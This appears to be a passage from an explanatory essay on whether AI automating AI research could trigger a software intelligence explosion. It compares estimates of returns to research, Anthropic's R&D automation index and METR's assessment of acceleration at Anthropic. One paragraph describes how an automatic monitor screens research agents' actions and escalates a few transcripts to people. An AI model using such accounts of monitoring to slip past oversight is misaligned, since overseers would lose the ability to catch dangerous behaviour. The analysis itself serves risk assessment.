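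AI might speed up its own development more than it speeds up safety research, or society's ability to understand and respond. Each new model would also be a bigger step up from the last, leaving fewer chances to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. Solomonoff had a similar worry in 1985, and asked readers to imagine people encountering relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in a single year.

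Ord adds that faster progress would widen the gap between competitors, making it more likely that one ends up far ahead of the rest. If progress were ten times faster, a company's six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

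## Estimates of whether the feedback is strong enough

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates when the returns ratio, r, is above 1. Nobody can observe r under those conditions yet, so researchers estimate it from past human research, assuming that AI would face the same growing difficulty.

When progress is steady, research effort grows just fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty, and then

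r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

This calculation gave the earlier figure of 5 for computer chips, and it doesn't require separate values of λ and β. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes the same quantity in terms of how efficiency changes when the number of researchers doubles. If efficiency doubles too, the return is 1, and if it quadruples, the return is 2.

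Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared the pace of software progress in several fields with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that software had probably improved faster. In their model, fully automating AI research would then set off a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a separate estimate from computer vision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published the oldest estimate in 2024. It concerns chess programs and is now mainly of historical interest.

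Tadepalli (2026) lists these values beside his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column below is calculated with λ = 0.6 for the case where AI does all the research.

| Source | Field | r | Range | Time per doubling of efficiency, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 9% longer |
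| Eth and Davidson | several fields | – | 1–4 | between equal and 27% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 7% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 18% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 8% shorter |
| Tadepalli | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 3% shorter |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend well below it. (Tadepalli constructed the range for chess himself, from a standard error.)

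### How growing computing power distorts the estimates

These estimates rely on years in which companies bought more and more chips, which can make r look too high.

Researchers need chips for experiments. If the supply of chips grows faster than the number of staff, counting only staff understates the growth of research effort and overstates how much people contributed to discoveries. Tadepalli counts the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has doubled about 1.24 times a year since late 2022. He also reports a broader measure from Ho and Whitfill, in which computing power has two-thirds of the weight and spending on it grows 3.7-fold a year. With this measure, research effort doubles 1.66 times a year, and his estimate of r falls from 1.07 to 0.8.

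The choice of whose staff to count matters even more. According to Tadepalli, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. Dividing the same software progress by that figure gives an r of about 4.4. A researcher who moves from one company to another adds to the second company's staff but not to the field's, so growth at a few leading companies may overstate the growth in effort. But those companies may do most of the research that matters.

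Larger training runs also inflate the measured efficiency of software, because the transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale. If we count only the gains that don't depend on scale, r drops to roughly 0.1. That is surely too low, since it excludes the gains from inventing the transformer.

Another error can make r look too low. The method assumes steady progress, but if research effort has recently sped up, its full effect on software may not have appeared yet. Tadepalli's staff figures start in late 2022, while three of his four sources on efficiency cover roughly the decade from 2012. If effort grew more slowly in that decade, the growth rate he divides by is too high.

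An experiment could separate the effects of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of each, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### Two conditions instead of one

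Tadepalli has a more basic objection to using a single r. In Jones's equation, all research labour is interchangeable, so some large number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress:

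- *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.
- *Efficiency* is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Doing a familiar task better also counts as efficiency.

He combines them in a model like the one Aghion and colleagues built for the whole economy. In his model, research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and both the number of human researchers and the stock of chips for running AI are fixed.

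If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks that AI can't, and this limits the speed of research however much AI labour there is.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, the amount of AI labour limits progress. Suppose a laboratory has 100 people and enough chips to do the work of another 900. Even if AI learns to do nearly every task, the laboratory never has more than 1,000 researchers' worth of labour, because the same chips must be divided among more tasks. Tadepalli compares better efficiency to population growth among automated researchers.

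In the model, efficiency rises in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). With σ for how easily tasks replace one another, an explosion requires both

efficiency returns: λη/β > 1

capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns are the r of the earlier estimates, applied to the cost of running AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling that the human bottleneck places on research doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the long run, the smaller of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

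In this model, research progress can explode even though research is never fully automated. The human share of tasks might fall from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, with the same number of people concentrating on fewer tasks. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how fast the share falls, which Tadepalli thinks is easier to measure today than the date of full automation.

### Where 1.07 and 3.45 come from

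Tadepalli averages four measures of efficiency and divides the average by the growth in staff. The last column of the table below shows the result for each measure alone.

| Measure | Doublings per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 1.69 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computation needed to train language models to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 1.43 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
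| Computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition | 1.33 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.13 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.33 doublings a year, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. Without the last row, the returns would be about 1.26. The first measure is closest to the quantity the model uses, but it comes from the prices of a few open models over a short period.

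Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so capability is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and calculates as follows:

1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 times a year.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth and larger training runs for the rest. That leaves 1.28 doublings a year from software.
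3. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The human share therefore halves about 1.67 times a year.
4. With σ = 0.61, halving the human share raises the ceiling on research almost sixfold. The ceiling then doubles about 4.3 times a year.
5. Dividing by the 1.24 yearly doublings of staff gives capability returns of 3.45.

The third step is the weakest. To estimate how much work each doubling automates, Tadepalli assumes that research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's own test tasks. Only 15 of the tasks with measured lengths took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which real research often lacks. The calculation assumes, too, that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.

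Even so, Tadepalli's estimate of capability returns stays above 1 if either of two assumptions changes alone. Fitting the distribution to tasks longer than one hour instead of four gives about 1.37, and assuming that tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0) gives 1.35. Making both changes lowers the estimate to about 0.53.

### An explosion in 49% of simulated draws

To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli gave each of the six inputs a range, drew a random value from each range 200,000 times, and calculated both returns for every draw.

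| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

In the middle 95% of draws, efficiency returns ranged from 0.45 to 2.52 and capability returns from 0.60 to 8.22. The median capability return was only 2.01 because the ranges for σ and for the distribution of task lengths extend further below his central values than above them.

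Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would change the percentage. When a central estimate lies just above the threshold and could easily be twice or half as large, roughly half of the draws will fall on each side. He also thinks the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is exactly right. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

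The simulation also counts any draw above the threshold as an explosion, even if progress accelerates only slightly. With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.07, software efficiency would have to double about 25 times, to more than 30 million times its initial level, before doublings took half as long as at the start.

Tadepalli is more confident in a different result, that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. Efficiency returns were the smaller of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove only 24%.

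He suggests that governments wanting to slow AI should therefore consider limiting gains in efficiency before gains in capability. At his central estimate, efficiency returns would need to fall by only about 6% to rule out an explosion in the model. But at the upper end of his range, they would need to fall by 60%, so the estimate is a poor guide to how strict a limit would have to be.

The model may miss some routes to an explosion. If AI became much better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count that only as higher efficiency on one task. He also does not examine what would happen if people had no tasks left.

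### A threshold of 15% per point of capability

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now. Because the strength of a loop in their model is the product of the elasticities along it, they can write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as three factors:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (AI capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

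The return to research is again r. They set it to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. Each doubling of training compute has been associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

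They have almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point on the index. At roughly that rate, the 4.5 points gained from one doubling of efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

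They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster, so the calculation assumes no speed-up at that point. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

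### How fragile the 9% is

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough and think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the figure drops to about 4%. Faster engineering also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Both corrections put the feedback further below the threshold.

The data are also mismatched, because the calculation combines a speed-up reported for one model with the score of another. The engineers reported the speed-up in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

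The biggest problem is that 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably rising. Suppose engineers became 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, then reached four times their original productivity over the last six. The average is still 9%, but the gain per point was 4% in the first part and 18% in the second, and 18% is above the threshold. Nobody has data that would rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

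The threshold is uncertain too. They cite estimates of yearly algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some cover only the main training stage and others cover all the methods used to build a model. If research effort triples each year and the third factor stays the same, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
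|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms are progressing at the same rate, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

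The third factor depends on whether better algorithms can substitute for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which they can't. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. When T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect until the company buys more chips.

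They add that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, people or AI systems would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. If enough such algorithms exist, an explosion depends less on new chips than past data suggest.

### Why the two papers differ

Tadepalli finds an explosion about as likely as not in his simulations, while Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback too weak for one. Their estimates of the return to research are almost the same, 1.07 and 1. They differ mainly in how much extra research they expect from better software.

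Cunningham and colleagues measure what AI contributes today, when people still do much of the work. With a gain of 9% per point, 1% better algorithms add only about 0.56% to research effort. Multiplying this by a return of 1 gives a total strength of 0.56 for the feedback. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for the return in language models instead gives 1.06, just above the threshold.

Tadepalli analyses the long run, when AI supplies most of the labour. If efficiency is then the bottleneck, as he expects, 1% higher efficiency adds about 1% to research effort. His model also allows for a much weaker effect early on. If AI does the work of 10 researchers alongside 90 people, and can do at least a tenth of the tasks, 1% higher efficiency adds only 0.1% to total research effort. Both papers could therefore be right, with the feedback too weak today but strong enough later.

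Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues also define "capability" differently. Tadepalli treats it as a share of tasks, which he derives from time horizons with a detailed model. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a score and try to measure its effect on research without modelling how research works. Tadepalli thinks his method makes better use of historical data but needs more assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues' method would work well if companies measured capability's effect on research directly, but they mostly haven't.

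Both papers rely on returns estimated largely from human research, and AI labour may run into diminishing returns sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The evidence is weak because METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run, but the task is the kind of work that an AI would do to improve its successor.

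### Whether the estimates include rising complexity

In Tadepalli's model, research difficulty, β, is constant. His estimate therefore includes how much complexity has slowed research so far, but not any tendency for that effect to grow. If the parts of AI systems become more interdependent as the systems improve, which is a premise of the "complexity brake" argument, future returns will be lower than past ones.

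With returns this close to the threshold, even a small rise in difficulty could end the acceleration. If λ is 0.6, an r of 1.07 means each doubling of efficiency takes about 47% more work than the last, and acceleration would end if that figure rose to 52%. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89, each doubling takes only about 25% more work, so difficulty could rise much more steeply before progress stopped accelerating.

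Cunningham and colleagues come a little closer to the critics' argument. In one version of their model, an AI system depends on two algorithms, but AI can improve only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while, then stalls because AI can't improve the other. They call this pattern a "growth spurt". They expect such spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work, especially those with results that are easy to check, than at others.

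This bottleneck between parts differs from the problem in the design model, where improving one part can make another worse. Neither paper includes anything like design complexity, d*, or measures whether it is rising. If d* is rising, r should fall over time when researchers measure it in the same field and in the same way. The published estimates can't show such a trend because they come from different fields and count research effort differently.

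## What AI has done so far to the pace of AI development

If each improvement in AI helps produce the next, AI should improve at a rising rate even when a company adds no people or chips. Critics who point to growing complexity expect AI to produce much more code and many more experiments while whole systems improve much less, because somebody still has to make the parts work together.

A laboratory could write eight times as much code, improve its models twice as fast, and still depend on new chips to keep going. Figures about code and research tasks are therefore of little use until we know how much of the gain reaches the finished models.

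### From more code to finished products

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude AI models wrote over 80% of the code added to its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research eight times the code makes possible. He finds that if a line of code is still as useful as it was before 2025, all the standard models imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, then eight times the code and no more of anything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much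 research. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption that code is as useful as before is also doubtful, because when code takes almost no effort to produce, people ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write themselves.

In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent similarly reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. METR gives tentative reasons to think respondents overestimated even these gains.

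The gap is wider when researchers count finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both figures described the same projects, each doubling of coding activity would have brought only about 19% more releases. That is close to what the critics predict, but release counts can also be misleading, because a company that used to put ten changes into each monthly release might now put in thirty and still release once a month.

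Anthropic has had the same problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, the human review required before code goes into use became the constraint. Programmers know this bottleneck effect as Amdahl's law.

A laboratory can loosen this constraint by letting AI do some of the checking. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, an automatic monitor at Anthropic already examines every action of the company's research agents, usually within seconds. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only about 50 of those reach a person. But these systems look for dangerous behaviour, and deciding whether a change will make the next model better takes a different kind of review.

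It is unclear whether laboratories get more or less out of extra code than other software firms do. An ordinary firm has to fit new features into a product that customers already use, and the features are worth something only if customers want them. A laboratory can start using a better internal tool the same day, and it can score many changes automatically. But it eventually has to combine its changes in a training run that may last months, and Gundlach and colleagues found that gains measured separately partly disappear when the changes are combined. Some improvements also show up only in large experiments, which require chips that extra code can't supply.

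### Research that AI can do by itself

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that agents can complete every technical step and still not produce research that experts accept.

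In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

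Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works without people. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

| Level of automation | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
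|---|---|
| 5 (fully autonomous) | none |
| 4 (AI leads) | 26% |
| 3 (AI collaborates) | about 64% or more |
| 0 to 2 | under 10% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other work records to build the index. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that the company sampled 20% of its activities each week in July and had a Claude-based agent classify 15,000 tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge how much work AI had done is a weakness, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Outsiders also have no standard method for comparing the result with another company's.

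The index doesn't measure speed, but we can use it to estimate a speed-up if we assume that its percentages are shares of the time the work would have taken without AI. If the 26% that Claude leads now took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time needed for the work it collaborates on, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would then come from AI as an assistant, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

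The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A few months of data is limited evidence for such a forecast.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence about finished models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

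Most of the evidence that Anthropic allowed to be published comes from the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result partly depends on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept rising at the same rate.

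METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, because those are the tasks benchmarks can score. AI may be improving more slowly at choosing research questions or judging whether an odd result matters. If so, a doubling on the index would overstate the gain in research ability.

The same study gives an example of how large gains in individual productivity may speed up overall development much less. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. The work of integration or a shortage of computing power for experiments could explain part of this gap. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them, and these numbers came from interviews and informal polls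 on Slack.

A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half as large a gain. This increase may matter more than the size of the latest gain. At Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, research productivity grows 15% for each point on Epoch's index, so it doubles after five points. If the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, and the reports are accurate for research as a whole, the feedback has passed the threshold. Both conditions are uncertain, and the second is probably false, because experiments don't speed up as much as staff do.

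### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so compute growth can't explain why the company's progress sped up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR thinks they can't explain why it has lasted.

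Jones's equation gives some support to this reasoning. Suppose that research effort triples every year, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and that a breakthrough doubles the pace of progress. The field then uses up the easier improvements sooner, and the advantage wears off. After one year progress is only about 1.35 times as fast as before the breakthrough, and after two years about 1.15 times. A single boost from AI would fade in the same way. For the pace to stay doubled, AI's help or some other contribution has to keep growing.

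The timing doesn't fit neatly with a simple account in which AI sped up its own development, though. Progress sped up around October 2025, but four months later Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. It could already have been a useful assistant by then. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought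 it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so that the company makes two years of progress in one. Its August risk report put the speed-up below that threshold, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagrees in part, finding it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. The later statements appear in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and in a filing for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compares the last two.

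| Date in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | research significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| September | system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times as fast, but no sustained doubling due to AI |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | about twice as fast, probably mostly due to AI |
| 9 November | system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
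| 10 November | stock-market filing | threshold met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two can both be true, because the system card assesses one model, while the filing describes the direction Anthropic expects its research to take. METR's figures are also compatible with AI having less than doubled the pace of progress. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With this much uncertainty, a difference of a few tenths in the estimate can determine whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

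### What the public measures show

AI progress also sped up in 2024, well before AI did much research. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, including its own index and METR's time horizon. The speedup seems to have come from people developing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

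Since then Epoch's index has climbed steadily. It rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score would have gained about 13 extra points by September 2026, but there was no extra gain close to that size.

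METR's time horizon showed no clear sign of a further acceleration in early 2026 either. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at a 50% success rate, but well within the margin of error. At an 80% success rate, it was on the trend or just below it. Naam, who proposed the square law in 2014, reached a sceptical conclusion in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), where he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

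These findings don't necessarily contradict METR's report, which came later and covers a single company. Epoch can score only the models that outsiders are able to test, while METR included Anthropic's unreleased ones. Epoch's trend also follows the best model from any company, so Anthropic could double its own pace for a while, by catching up with a rival or pulling ahead, without changing the trend much. The two indices may also measure different things. Todd suggests that Anthropic's may give heavy weight to coding tasks, at which AI has improved especially fast. If Anthropic's speed-up is real and other companies share it, it should appear in the public measures once the companies release their newer models.

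### Why a doubling doesn't settle the question

Nobody has yet observed AI progress with people and chips held fixed. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, but it kept growing. Steady purchases of chips can support rapid progress even when the returns ratio is below 1.

METR's main result also compares two averages, the rate before October 2025 and the rate after it. A constant twofold speed-up would produce such a result, and so would the early part of an explosion, so we need to know whether the rate is still rising. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is consistent with a continuing rise, but the increase is small compared with the second estimate's uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

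METR looked for signs that progress would soon reach a limit. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, and it thinks there is a significant risk of further acceleration. This counts against the critics, at least in the short run, because rising complexity should cause strong diminishing returns. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic also removed the analysis from the public report, so nobody else can judge whether difficulty is rising.

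The cleanest test would be for a laboratory to keep the same staff and chips for a year, let its AI systems keep improving, and see whether progress sped up. No company is likely to do this while it has competitors. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. As Tadepalli complains, each laboratory reports different statistics, and it isn't clear that any of them are the right ones for predicting an explosion.
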